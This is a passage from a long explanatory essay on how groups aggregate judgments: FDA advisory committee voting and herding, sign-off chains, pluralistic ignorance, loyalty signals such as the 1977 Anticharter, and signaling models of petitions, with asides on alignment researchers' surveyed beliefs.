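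*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 563 meetings and 1,091 voting questions from 1999 to 2016. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26% when members switched from voting in turn to voting simultaneously. After adjusting for differences between products, questions and members, the researchers estimate that it fell from 44.5% to 32.1%. The researchers' explanation is that a member can stay quiet during the discussion if she expects to hear her colleagues' votes and reasons before casting her own, but has to ask her questions beforehand if everyone votes at once.

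To test this, the researchers measured how broad the discussion was at each meeting. They used software that places words with similar meanings close together in an abstract space, and calculated how widely the words spoken were spread. Discussions became broader after August 2007. Members also shared the speaking time more equally, and the proportion of questions they addressed to one another by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. Votes were less likely to be unanimous when the discussion was broader. The researchers calculated that this change in discussion accounted for 52.5% of the fall in unanimity.

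After discussion was accounted for, the remaining effect of the voting rule was nearly half of the total, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Its margin of error included both no herding and enough herding to explain the entire fall, so the result doesn't rule out herding.

The two studies conflict, though. In Newham and Midjord's simulations, herding alone raises unanimity by 14 to 17 percentage points, so ending it would account for most of the 19-point drop in their data. If more than half of that drop came from better discussion, they have probably overestimated herding. Their method assumes that members' private information was comparable under both rules, but fuller discussion gives members better and more varied information before they vote. But broader discussion cannot easily explain patterns in the exact order of votes cast before 2007, which Newham and Midjord also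 used. Probably both the end of herding and better discussion contributed to the drop, and herding accounts for less of it than they estimated.

The *Management Science* researchers also looked at what happened to drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved. A boxed warning is the most serious safety warning on an American drug label.

| Outcome | Voting in turn | Voting at once |
|---|---|---|
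| Committee recommended approval | 67.2% (78 of 116) | 72.1% (155 of 215) |
| Approved drug later withdrawn | 8.6% (6 of 70) | 3.4% (5 of 145) |
| Boxed warning added after approval | 32.6% (14 of 43) | 8.8% (6 of 68) |
| Existing boxed warning later strengthened | 22.2% (6 of 27) | 18.2% (14 of 77) |

Committees recommended slightly more drugs than before, so their better safety record didn't come from refusing more. But the dangers of drugs approved later have had less time to emerge. When the researchers allowed for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings remained statistically significant. Eleven withdrawals are too few to support a firm conclusion.

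### What else changed in 2007

Every committee changed its rule at the same time, so none kept the old one for comparison. Quite a lot else changed around then, and any of it could have produced some of the difference.

The change that most complicates the discussion theory is in the FDA's guidance, which told chairs to generate "a robust discussion" before any vote and to seek the views of all members, including those without a vote. Committees may have talked more broadly because the chairs followed this instruction, and the new voting method may have had little effect.

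The switch from voting aloud to raising hands also meant that members could no longer qualify their votes. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees*, pointed out that a member voting aloud could attach conditions to a "yes" and so shift the meaning of the question for the next speaker. Some of the old unanimity may have come from people agreeing to slightly different things.

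Committee membership was also changing as the FDA tightened its rules on members with financial ties to drug companies, after a controversy over a 2005 vote in which ten of 32 members had such ties. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees* links a sharp drop in the average expertise of drug committees to an act of Congress that effectively excluded members with these ties. Members with less expertise would have had less reliable private judgments and might have disagreed more often under any voting rule.

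To address several of these problems, the *Management Science* researchers controlled for members' expertise and financial conflicts, compared meetings under the same chair, and repeated the analysis using only the three years on either side of the change. The results held up. But none of these checks can separate the effect of the voting rule from the effect of the accompanying instruction to talk more. The comparison would have been much stronger if the FDA had randomly chosen half its committees to keep voting in turn for a few years.

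*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined meetings of the FDA's panel on heart and circulation devices from 1997 to 2005. Members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or at once. This earlier finding fits badly with simple herding, in which late voters should join the majority. However, the analysis included only meetings with at least one dissenter, so it left out any in which herding had made the vote unanimous. Across many more committees, Newham and Midjord found a faint pattern in the other direction. When voting in turn, members further along the table were slightly more likely to match the vote just before theirs.

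*Innovation Adoption by Committee* (2024), which also draws on meeting transcripts, reports that deliberation significantly increases these committees' accuracy, but that changing the rules of deliberation or the membership doesn't always help. No procedure can supply missing evidence, though, and in July 2026 a panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). A month earlier, another panel had unanimously backed Moderna's flu vaccine (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*).

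### Chains of sign-offs

Many organizations decide about risk through a series of sign-offs, in which officials sign a form to accept responsibility for a launch or release. An engineer signs first, then her manager, then the head of safety, and finally an executive. Each can see the earlier signatures, just as FDA advisory committee members voting in turn know the earlier votes, but the signers often haven't had a day of discussion first.

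Bikhchandani and colleagues used their own paper as an example in 1992. A referee who learns that another journal has rejected a paper will lean towards rejecting it, and a third referee who knows of two rejections will lean further, so a good paper can become unpublishable. The 2021 survey describes patients waiting for a transplant who turn down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue did.

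In the model, a full set of signatures may be weak evidence of safety. Suppose five reviewers each have independent evidence on whether a product is safe, right two times in three, and all five approve it. If they judged separately, each approval doubles the odds that the product is safe, so together they multiply the odds by 32. If they signed in turn, seeing only the earlier signatures, the five approvals multiply the odds by only 2.5, and ten would do the same. Four separate approvals and one refusal multiply the odds by 8, so they are better evidence of safety than five approvals given in turn.

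A chain is less wasteful when the signers check different things. If one person is responsible for the software and another for the brakes, the software reviewer ought to rely on the brake reviewer's signature, because she has no evidence of her own about brakes. This becomes a problem when people at the end of the chain are supposed to judge the whole product but treat the earlier signatures as if someone else had already judged it. An executive may think four experts found the product safe when each found only that one part met its specification.

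Hiding the earlier signatures would stop the copying, but hiding the evidence behind them would leave later reviewers worse informed. The *Management Science* researchers advise committees to share information but hold back judgments until everyone has voted. For a sign-off, all the reviewers could read the same test results and question one another, then each write down a verdict and a probability of serious failure before seeing anyone else's. The official who makes the final decision would open the verdicts together. If one reviewer had put the chance of a serious failure at 30% and the others at 2%, the official could ask why before signing.

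## How colleagues misjudge what others think

In the mid-1990s the board of PEERS, a small public health group in Denver, spent months planning an illegal needle exchange. Letting drug users swap used needles for clean ones can prevent the spread of HIV, but the city council had voted against decriminalizing needle exchanges. One outspoken board member proposed going ahead anyway. The other eight were uneasy, but for months none of them said so. "I didn't think anyone else felt the same way I did," Mary Seawell, the vice president, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review. When she finally objected, several others quickly agreed.

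Seawell still thought the plan was a mistake, but she was wrong about what the rest of the board thought. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most members privately think. Their error is in a second-order belief, a belief about what other people believe. In an information cascade, by contrast, people decide that their colleagues know better.

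### Why people misread silence

A lecturer asks if there are any questions. Half the room is lost, but nobody raises a hand. Each confused student keeps quiet to avoid looking stupid, yet assumes the others are quiet because they understand. The psychologists Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland found the same mistake in a 1987 experiment with a confusing assignment. Participants who admitted that embarrassment had stopped them from asking for help thought the others hadn't asked because they weren't confused.

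Miller's *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) offers two explanations for why people misjudge what others think. People feel their own embarrassment directly but have to infer other people's, so they believe that it affects them more than it affects others. They also overestimate how visible their feelings are. Managers, for example, overestimate how clearly they have delivered negative feedback, but not positive feedback. An engineer who calls a test result "interesting" in a doubtful tone may think she has objected to a launch and, when nobody responds, conclude that nobody shares her doubt.

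In larger groups, people can't observe everyone, so they judge the group's opinion by the members they hear most. In a 1972 study at Vassar, then a liberal college, students thought their peers were more liberal than themselves, apparently because the most liberal students and teachers were also the most vocal. Prison guards and prisoners have each overestimated their own side's hostility to the other, and those with the harshest views tended to appoint themselves as spokesmen. Meeting more colleagues may not correct such a mistake, because once quieter members start repeating what they think is the majority view, they become further evidence for it.

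### From fraternities to campus drinking

The psychologist Floyd Allport described an "illusion of universality of opinions" in 1924, and he and his student Daniel Katz renamed it pluralistic ignorance in 1931. Katz had surveyed American college students and found that most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities. Most of them still consistently voted to keep minorities out. These members were a majority but believed they were a minority, so the fraternities kept a policy that most of their members didn't privately support.

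In 1993 Deborah Prentice and Miller reported a similar pattern in attitudes to alcohol. Most students believed that their peers were more comfortable with campus drinking than they themselves were. At most half of students can be less comfortable than the median student, so many of them had to be wrong.

Such a mistaken belief can become true. According to Miller's review, some people gradually adopt the attitude they had wrongly attributed to everyone else, while others keep professing it without holding it and feel alienated from the group. Some employees who wrongly believe that their colleagues are relaxed about a risk may become relaxed about it themselves. A survey taken a few years later would then find no gap between what people thought and what they believed others thought.

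Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, tested whether telling students that they misjudge each other's comfort with drinking would change how much they drank. New students attended one of two discussions, the first about this misjudgment and the second about how to make decisions in a drinking situation. Months later, students from the first discussion were drinking less than those from the second. The effect was largest among the students most open to social influence, which suggests that the discussion worked by weakening the pressure they felt from their peers.

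### Five hundred husbands in Riyadh

The strongest causal test comes from Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives take a job. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh in groups of about 30. The men in each group came from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the others. Answering anonymously on their phones, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then asked them to guess how many of the others had agreed, and offered a $20 gift card for the closest guess. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

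Men who supported women working guessed that about 19 of the 29 other men did too, while opponents guessed that about 13 did. The true number was about 25. Both groups assumed to some extent that other men thought as they did, but both greatly underestimated support.

The researchers showed a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their own session. Each man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with employers. Three to five months later, interviewers called the men to ask what their wives had done since.

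| Outcome | Men not told | Men told |
|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife employed outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The difference in employment could easily be due to chance, because the study was too small to detect a modest change. The later figures also rely on the husbands' own reports and leave out about a quarter of the original sample. But months afterwards, the men who had seen the true figure still gave higher estimates of their neighbours' support (57% against 44%), so they hadn't forgotten it.

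The information had just as large an effect on sign-ups when Bursztyn and colleagues looked only at men who had supported allowing women to work from the start, so persuading opponents probably explains little of the result. In a separate national survey, support was 80% when a technique concealed each man's answer and 82% when men were asked directly, so the 87% does not seem to be mainly politeness towards the researchers.

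The wording of the question matters more. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely reproduced the underestimation but found markedly different patterns in answers about how women's work affects the family. Employees might likewise underestimate their colleagues' support for more safety testing but correctly judge their support for a delayed release. Evidence that people misjudge support for one statement doesn't show that they misjudge support for a letter containing a stronger one.

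### Hundreds of other guesses

Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, reviewed 81 papers containing 434 measurements of what people believed about others' opinions, behaviour or characteristics. More than half of the respondents came within half a standard deviation of the truth in only a fifth of the measurements. The errors mostly leaned one way, whereas careless guesses would scatter evenly around the right answer. In almost half of the measurements, people who erred on one side outnumbered those who erred on the other by more than 2.5 to 1.

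People judged their own group more accurately than other groups, although that comparison comes mainly from studies of American Democrats and Republicans. If the same is true at work, engineers will know one another's views better than the executives' views.

Giving people accurate information moved their beliefs in the intended direction in all but one of the studies that measured this, though the beliefs seldom became fully accurate. Behaviour was harder to change. Most of the large effects came from studies that measured behaviour immediately after giving the information, and many that waited found little or no effect. The effect on job applications in Riyadh months later is therefore not typical.

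Bursztyn and Yang also warn that journals may prefer to publish studies that find people mistaken. Most of this research assumes that people answer truthfully about themselves. If employees understate their worries even in a survey, a colleague who correctly guesses that they are more worried than they admit will be counted as mistaken.

### Directors who keep their doubts to themselves

Psychologists had studied pluralistic ignorance for decades before management researchers took it up, according to *Pluralistic ignorance*, a history of the concept. In one application to business, published in 2005, James Westphal and Michael Bednar surveyed outside directors, who sit on a company's board without working for it, at more than 200 midsized public corporations. Their job includes judging the company's strategy independently, but when a company was performing badly, outside directors were likely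 to keep their doubts to themselves if the rest of the board expressed none. Their silence encouraged the other directors to stay silent, and the company persisted with the strategy.

Directors were most likely to misjudge their colleagues' views when they differed in gender, education or work background and had few friends on the board. A director with a friend on the board can ask him privately what he thinks before the meeting, and may discover that he has doubts too. But people also often blame silence on close-knit groups, whose members don't want to spoil the harmony. Social ties can evidently encourage or discourage dissent, and the psychologist Benoît Monin told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that researchers hadn't yet worked out when each happens.

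A survey like this can't fully separate misjudgment from fear. A director who knows that everyone shares her doubts may still stay quiet to protect her seat. Westphal suggested having directors write down a strategy's pros and cons anonymously for the chair to read aloud, which would help with both problems. He also suggested appointing a devil's advocate. That would raise objections but tell the board little about what anyone believes, since everyone knows the advocate is playing a part.

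### What alignment researchers believe about each other

In the spring of 2024, AE Studio, a technology company, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that respondents first said how far they agreed with each of a series of statements, and later how far they thought the alignment community as a whole agreed with it.

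They were good at predicting which kinds of research their colleagues favoured. They knew that the community was most enthusiastic about testing models and studying their inner workings, and least enthusiastic about theory. They did worse on several more general questions:

- Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, within five years. They thought the community did expect it.
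- They generally rejected the idea that making AI more capable and making it safe were mutually exclusive goals, but predicted that the community would accept it.
- They overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much their colleagues valued high intelligence, and underestimated how much they valued hard work and collaboration.

The first two errors may have the same cause as the one at Vassar. Researchers who expect AGI soon have more reason to write about it than those who don't, so the community may hear more from the first group. But the survey had no question about whether anyone was hiding an opinion, so it doesn't show that fear caused the misjudgment it found. The survey is also more than two years old, and researchers' forecasts may have changed since then.

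The gap may also come from who answered the survey. AE Studio recruited nearly all of its respondents through a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who work on AI risk. When respondents guessed what "the community" thought, they may have been thinking of people who never saw the post. If those people did expect AGI soon, the guesses were right and the sample was unrepresentative.

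A similar dispute arose over AE Studio's companion survey of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Commenters on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* disagreed about whether effective altruists were really lukewarm about longtermism, the view that protecting the far future should be a priority. One side attributed the result to less committed members, who prefer causes with nearer-term benefits. The other replied that nearly all the respondents were highly engaged, and that respondents' guesses about the community were closer to the results of a 2020 survey. This could mean that the guesses had lagged behind a real change of opinion, or that the 2020 survey had reached a more representative group.

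Respondents may also give answers that differ from their real views. In a discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one commenter remembered feeling uneasy in 2020 about giving genuine probabilities in a survey of researchers, for fear of making the community "seem a bit weird". The commenter gave them anyway, but others with the same worry might not have.

*Community polls on alignment controversies II* reports that people the organizers had talked to had "very different intuitions" about where the alignment community stood. If their guesses were scattered in all directions, this would be ordinary uncertainty rather than pluralistic ignorance, which requires most people to be wrong in the same direction.

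AE Studio's survey included people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but it covered a field spread over dozens of organizations. People who share an office may know each other's views better, or they may have more reason to hide their own. To find out, someone would have to ask a random sample of one company's staff what they think and what they believe their colleagues think.

### Why it matters that everyone learns together

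Suppose three engineers, Ana, Ben and Carla, all want to postpone a launch. Each will say so at the meeting only if they expect the other two to do the same. At first, each believes the others want to go ahead, so nobody speaks up.

A colleague then tells each of them privately that all three agree, without mentioning the other conversations. Ana now knows that Ben agrees with her, but she assumes that he still thinks he is alone and will keep quiet, so she keeps quiet too. The colleague then tells each of them, again privately, that the other two have also heard the news. Ana now knows that Ben knows. But as far as she can tell, Ben doesn't know that she knows, so he will expect her to stay silent and will stay silent himself. A third round would leave the same doubt one step further back. If the colleague had told all three together, each would have seen the others hear it, and no such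 doubt would remain.

The fact would then be common knowledge, meaning that each person would know it, know that the others know it, and so on without limit. The three will still stay silent if they expect silence from each other, but they would have one less good reason to expect it. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", the crowd can already see that the emperor is naked, but when a child says so, they all hear it at once, so each person knows that the others know it too.

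A poll can show staff how many of their colleagues hold a view, but only if the results are published rather than shown only to managers. Katz and Richard Schanck wrote in 1938 that supporters of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, had tried to suppress straw polls and had fooled even politicians about how popular the ban was. Once a proper count appeared, they wrote, Prohibition "collapsed like a punctured balloon". The Depression also helped to end it, by making the government more eager to tax alcohol again.

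But an anonymous total doesn't show who will act. Ana could read that everyone in her team wants a delay and still wonder whether Ben will say so in front of the boss. If Ben and Carla have signed a public letter, they have already said so, and all three know that the others can read the same list. John Schulman wanted his signature to have this effect in July 2026.

The men in Riyadh changed their behaviour even though each read the figure privately on his own phone. A husband could sign up his wife even if no one else did the same, as long as he expected less disapproval. Common knowledge matters most for actions that are safe or useful only when others join in, such as contradicting a manager at a meeting.

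### When people had guessed too high

Correcting a misperception can also reduce support. Of the men in Riyadh who had overestimated their neighbours' support for women working, 30.9% signed up their wives if they didn't see the true figure and 28.2% if they did. The difference is in the expected direction, but there were only 126 such men, so it could well be chance. If employees believe that 70% of their colleagues support a letter and then learn from a poll that only 45% do, some who would have signed with the majority may decide not to.

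Employees may stay silent even when they know that their colleagues agree with them. As Miller points out, learning that most people agree with you lowers the number of critics you expect, but not necessarily the chance that somebody will rebuke you. In a 2005 study, researchers corrected students' beliefs about how much sexual risk their peers took. Over the next six months, women reported fewer partners and men reported using condoms more, but neither reported any change in how much they talked to their partners about safe sex, though the students had also set that as a goal. An employee who learns that nine in ten colleagues share her worry about a product may still have to raise it with a manager who doesn't.

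## How signing becomes a display of loyalty

A manager who receives a letter signed by her staff can work out who didn't sign by checking the names against the staff directory. A public petition doesn't allow this, because nobody has a list of the people who saw it and declined. Once employees realize that their manager can identify non-signers, some will sign to avoid being one of them. Their signatures are then loyalty signals, public acts that people perform to show allegiance to a leader or group, whatever they think of the content.

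### When the missing names stand out

Suppose a letter supporting the chief executive is going round a company of 100 people. Two employees oppose him and don't intend to sign. The other 98 support him and will eventually sign, in no particular order, as they come out of meetings or back from holiday.

| Signed | Not signed | Chance that a given non-signer opposes the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
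| 0 | 100 | 2% |
| 50 | 50 | 4% |
| 90 | 10 | 20% |
| 97 | 3 | 67% |

When 50 of the 100 people have signed, not having signed is weak evidence of opposition. At 97 signatures, two of the three people left are opponents, and the third may be a supporter who is still on a flight. Her opinion hasn't changed, but a colleague going by the list alone would now put the chance that she opposes the chief executive at 67%, up from 2% before anyone signed.

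Punishing non-signers also becomes easier as more people sign. If the chief executive can do without three people and picks them at random from those who haven't signed, each non-signer has a 6% chance of dismissal when 50 of 100 have signed. When 97 have signed, all three non-signers can expect to be dismissed. An opponent who felt safe not signing at noon may therefore sign by evening. If he does, and the traveller signs when she lands, the only remaining non-signer is certain to be an opponent.

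These figures assume that almost every supporter signs. If 30 of the 98 supporters never sign letters, the list has 68 names, and only two of the 32 non-signers (about 6%) are opponents. Dissenters are safer in a company where many people don't sign letters. An organizer who chases every signature removes that protection, even if she means no harm.

### Havel's greengrocer

*The Power of the Powerless*, a 1978 essay about communist Czechoslovakia by the playwright Václav Havel, contains the best-known description of a loyalty signal. A greengrocer hangs a poster reading "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. His headquarters sent it along with the onions and carrots, and he displays it because everyone does. If he refused, someone might accuse him of disloyalty.

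Havel took the poster to mean "I am obedient and therefore I have the right to be left in peace." The greengrocer directs this message at his superior, and it also protects him from informers. He hardly cares what the slogan means, but Havel argued that the wording matters because the greengrocer would be ashamed to display the words "I am afraid and therefore unquestioningly obedient", though they would be true. With a respectable slogan, he can ask what's wrong with workers uniting and avoid admitting to himself why he put it up.

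Signing a staff letter can become a display of loyalty if the letter mostly praises the company's mission. Reluctant employees can sign it without feeling that they have lied, while anyone who refuses has to explain what they have against the mission.

### The Anticharter

Havel invented the greengrocer, but thousands of real people had faced a similar choice the year before. In January 1977 some 240 Czechoslovaks published Charter 77, which called on the government to respect the human rights it had promised to uphold. The Communist Party's newspaper, *Rudé právo*, attacked the declaration without printing it, so most people could learn what it said only from foreign radio or illegal copies. Workplaces across the country still held meetings to condemn it. By 3 February the Party's Central Committee had received almost 11,500 resolutions against it.

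On 28 January the official artists' unions called actors, writers and other cultural figures to the National Theatre in Prague. An actress read a statement titled "For New Creative Deeds in the Name of Socialism and Peace", and the audience signed it. A similar meeting for popular musicians followed a week later. The authorities had the artists sign in front of television cameras, according to JSNS's *Charta, Anticharta. Podepsat, nepodepsat*, a Czech teaching guide.

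The statement soon became known as the Anticharter, although the translation in World History Commons' *Czechoslovak Anti-Charter 1977* never mentions Charter 77 by name. Most of it praises art, peace and the Soviet Union. One passage expresses contempt for people who serve imperialism, including "a small group of such backsliders and traitors" at home. Like the greengrocer, an artist could agree with something respectable in the text.

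*Rudé právo* printed the signers' names in instalments from 29 January to 12 February, according to the list reprinted in *Anticharta*. Artists who had missed the meetings could sign elsewhere and appear in a later issue, so for two weeks anyone could check whether a famous name was still missing. Radio Prague's *Musician Michal Prokop still ashamed of signature on 1977 "anti-Charter"* (2007) puts the total at about 9,000 names, while another count puts it at just over 7,000. Charter 77 had only 1,883 published signatories by November 1989, JSNS reports.

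Comparing the two totals reveals little about what people believed, because people were punished for signing Charter 77 and for refusing to sign the Anticharter. A Charter signature is therefore much better evidence of belief than an Anticharter signature. Many Charter signatories lost their jobs, and some went to prison, but only one of the first published signatories withdrew. Naegele (2002) reported for Radio Free Europe that artists who refused to sign the Anticharter risked a ban from public life. The documentary maker Kristina Vlachová refused and could not work in her profession until 1989. Signing the Anticharter could also bring rewards. The writer Bohumil Hrabal regained some of the opportunities to publish that the regime had restricted after the Soviet invasion of 1968.

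Some who signed the Anticharter clearly didn't believe in it. The dissident writer Milan Šimečka reportedly signed after the authorities threatened to stop his elder son from finishing his studies. The sociologist Jiřina Šiklová, who had signed Charter 77, told Naegele that those who signed the Anticharter often held the same opinions as the dissidents.

Others signed without paying attention. The rock musician Michal Prokop told Radio Prague that he had expected "another boring meeting" and understood what he had signed only when he saw it on television that evening. One theatre director later said he had taken the sheet for an attendance list. The actor Luděk Munzar said in 2013 that he had refused to sign, but his name is on the printed list.

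After 1989 all of them had good reason to play down any agreement with the regime, so their accounts can't establish how many signers were sincere. Prokop's is more believable than most because he admitted he was ashamed. He also said that fear had made people do things "that they probably didn't have to do". If so, some signers had overestimated the danger of refusing.

### What leaders learn from praise

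Almost everyone at those meetings signed the Anticharter, so only a refusal stood out, and the Party learned little about any one artist from a signature. A leader who wants to know which supporters will stand by him in a crisis needs a display of loyalty that some people are unwilling to give.

In *"Nauseating" Displays of Loyalty* (2008), the political scientist Victor Shih argued that ideological campaigns in China serve this purpose. Extravagant public praise for one leader is embarrassing, and it makes an official less acceptable to that leader's rivals. An official who wants to stay acceptable to them will therefore hold back, while a committed follower will be willing to go further. Shih tested this on the "Three Represents", a doctrine promoted by Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, and found that newspapers in provinces run by members of Jiang's faction tended to echo the campaign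 more.

In Shih's account, then, the praise showed whose side an official was on but was poor evidence of what he thought of the doctrine. A chief executive could likewise learn from an effusive letter which deputies had tied their careers to hers, without learning whether any of them thought her plan was safe.

Subordinates may also echo their superiors when nobody has asked for loyalty. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast considered a firm that can't directly check whether a worker's report is accurate, so it pays her more when the report is close to her manager's own findings. This gives the worker a reason to investigate properly, as long as she doesn't know what the manager thinks.

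Suppose an engineer earns more the closer her estimate is to what her manager later finds, and her tests suggest a 10% chance that a product will fail. If she doesn't know his view, 10% is also her best guess at what he will find, so she reports it. If she has overheard him say 2%, her best guess at what he will find may be 4%, and she has reason to report that instead. The manager then hears a number close to his own and becomes more confident, even though her number is partly based on his opinion.

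This problem can arise even if the manager sincerely wants the truth, because he judges the engineer's estimate against his own opinion. Prendergast showed that stronger rewards encourage workers to find things out but also to shade their reports toward what the manager believes. A fixed salary would remove the engineer's reason to say 4%, but also some of her reason to run the tests. Prendergast's argument is theoretical and doesn't measure how often workers shade their reports, but it suggests that a manager should ask for the engineer's figure before mentioning his own.

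### Why people enforce what they privately reject

People who give in to pressure sometimes go on to pressure others. Havel saw the greengrocer as someone who shares responsibility for the system he submits to. In *The Greengrocer's Kin*, Williams describes characters like him as doing much of the state's policing. During the campaign against Charter 77, lower Party bodies were often more radical than the leadership. Many resolutions they drafted demanded strict punishment for every signatory, but newspapers usually left out this demand when they printed the resolutions.

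Some of those officials no doubt meant it. But the sociologists Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy (2005) showed in *The Emperor's Dilemma* how people could come to enforce a norm that nearly everyone dislikes. They simulated a population in which a few true believers press others to follow a norm that everyone else privately opposes. Opponents comply when they feel enough pressure from the people they can observe. Under still more pressure, they begin to enforce the norm themselves, which adds to the pressure on others.

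The unpopular norm could take hold in one place and spread when people saw only their immediate neighbours, but it didn't spread when everyone could observe everyone else. This is partly because a few believers can make up a large share of one person's neighbours. Ten believers among 1,000 people are only 1% of the population, but if two of them are among someone's eight neighbours, they are 25% of the people she sees. Adding even a few random links between distant people made these cascades less likely, because the links exposed people to others who weren't enforcing the norm.

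If companies work like the simulation, a letter that most employees dislike might spread from team to team as long as each team sees only its own discussion. Friends in other departments could slow it by mentioning that nobody there has felt any need to sign. The simulation can't show how much pressure it would take for real employees to start urging their colleagues to sign, because it assumes the rules for when people do this.

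Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, put participants in groups whose other members appeared to share a mistaken judgment, about wine in one experiment and an academic text in the other. Many participants went along with the group. They then evaluated the other members, including one who had openly disagreed with the majority. Participants who had conformed criticized this dissenter in public, but were kinder when their evaluations were private.

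The researchers propose that people who have given in to a norm worry about looking insincere, and that they criticize dissenters to make their agreement look genuine. A third study found that observers did see people who enforced the norm as more sincere supporters of it. An employee who signs a letter reluctantly and then asks a colleague why he hasn't signed may therefore convince everyone, including other reluctant signers, that she believes in it.

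Strangers judging wine had little at stake, while employees have much more to lose if others doubt their loyalty. But employees may also be gentler with colleagues they like. Either way, the number of people urging others to sign is poor evidence of how many support a letter.

### When the support is real

People also praise leaders because they admire them. In Kuran's terms, sincere supporters keep the satisfaction of expressing their real views when they sign, so even a small reward or a friendly request is enough to persuade them. A chief executive who hired most of her staff and made many of them rich may be as popular as a list signed by 97% of them implies. The public messages that OpenAI employees posted in support of Altman in November 2023 could have come from affection, calculation or both.

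Support can be mostly sincere even where criticism is dangerous. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), by Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach and colleagues, examined Russian president Vladimir Putin's very high approval ratings in early 2015. The researchers used list experiments, in which people report only how many statements on a list apply to them, so that nobody can tell which ones. These put Putin's support at about 80%, within ten percentage points of the figure from direct questions. The researchers concluded that the ratings largely reflected what Russians thought. State television may have shaped those opinions, but that would be persuasion rather than preference falsification.

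The result doesn't carry over to every government. In *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States* (2019), Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used the same technique in China and found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points. The gap between public enthusiasm and private opinion therefore varies from place to place, and outsiders can't assume that it is small or large.

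### How to tell loyalty from belief

A company could test whether staff sign out of loyalty by changing the proposal while keeping the same sponsor. Suppose it randomly divides its staff in two, and tells one half that the chief executive supports releasing a product now and the other half that the chief executive supports delaying it. If 90% of the first half and 88% of the second sign in support, most of them are following the chief executive. If the figures are 90% and 30%, the content of the proposal matters a great deal. Few companies would run this experiment, since it requires misleading half the staff, but a leader who changes her mind in public creates a rough version of it. Employees who praise both positions within a month probably had no strong view of either, unless new evidence came out in between.

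Another test is to compare people who depend on the leader with people who don't. Fear of the chief executive can't explain much if employees who have already accepted jobs elsewhere sign as readily as those hoping for promotion. If they sign far less often, fear may explain a lot, though people who are leaving may also have liked her less to begin with.

People can also reveal their beliefs by what they do when the leader isn't watching. An engineer who publicly calls a product safe but quietly tells her family not to use it shows that she thinks it is unsafe.

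People's behavior after a leader falls is weaker evidence than it seems of whether they believed what they signed. According to Naegele, Havel told a gathering of Charter 77 signatories in 2002 that he could hardly imagine the November 1989 revolution without the mass participation of people who had signed the Anticharter. Their participation is consistent with the view that many had never believed in the Anticharter, but some may have been adapting to new rulers as they had to the old ones. What signers say after a chief executive retires quietly would be more revealing, provided that her successor doesn't care what anyone says about her.

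## What a signature count reveals about opinion

A chief executive who receives a letter signed by her staff can rarely test how sincere they are before she has to answer. She must decide from the text and the number of signatures whether to change course. Economists and political scientists have modelled this problem by assuming that each member of a crowd knows a little about whether the current policy is a mistake, and that the decision maker sees only how many of them took part.

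### Subtracting the people who always sign

*A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) divides the public by what would make them act. Extremists want one outcome whatever the facts. Some of them protest regardless of what they know, to manipulate the leader, while others stay at home and hope that she decides in ignorance. Many moderates also stay at home, because they are nearly indifferent between the policies and protesting takes effort. Activist moderates care enough to protest, but do so only if their own information favors a change in policy. The leader therefore subtracts the number of extremists she expects from the turnout and changes policy if enough protesters remain.

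Suppose about 100 employees sign every letter that criticizes management. A chief executive who knows this will treat about 60 signatures as informative on a letter with 160 names, and about five on a letter with 105. But if she thinks there could be anywhere from 60 to 140 regular signers, the letter with 160 names might have as few as 20 informative signatures or as many as 100.

Such noise can do harm. Lohmann (1994), in *Information Aggregation through Costly Political Action*, considered people who protest before a vote to inform voters, and found that the vote could turn out worse than if nobody had protested.

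### When more signatures don't help

Even a large crowd can't always overcome these problems. Battaglini (2017), in *Public Protests and Policy Making*, proved that if each person's information is too imprecise, a petition conveys nothing, however many informed people there are.

*Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests* (Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini, 2020) tests its theory with a game. A gold jar holds 60 gold balls and 40 silver ones, and a silver jar holds the reverse. A computer picks a jar at random, and five citizens each see one ball from it. Each can then send the policy maker a message telling her not to choose the silver jar. She sees how many messages arrive and guesses which jar was picked.

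Everyone earns more when the policy maker guesses correctly, but she and the citizens fear different mistakes. In one version, the payoffs make gold the better choice for her only if she is at least 77% sure of it, while citizens prefer gold once its probability reaches 13%.

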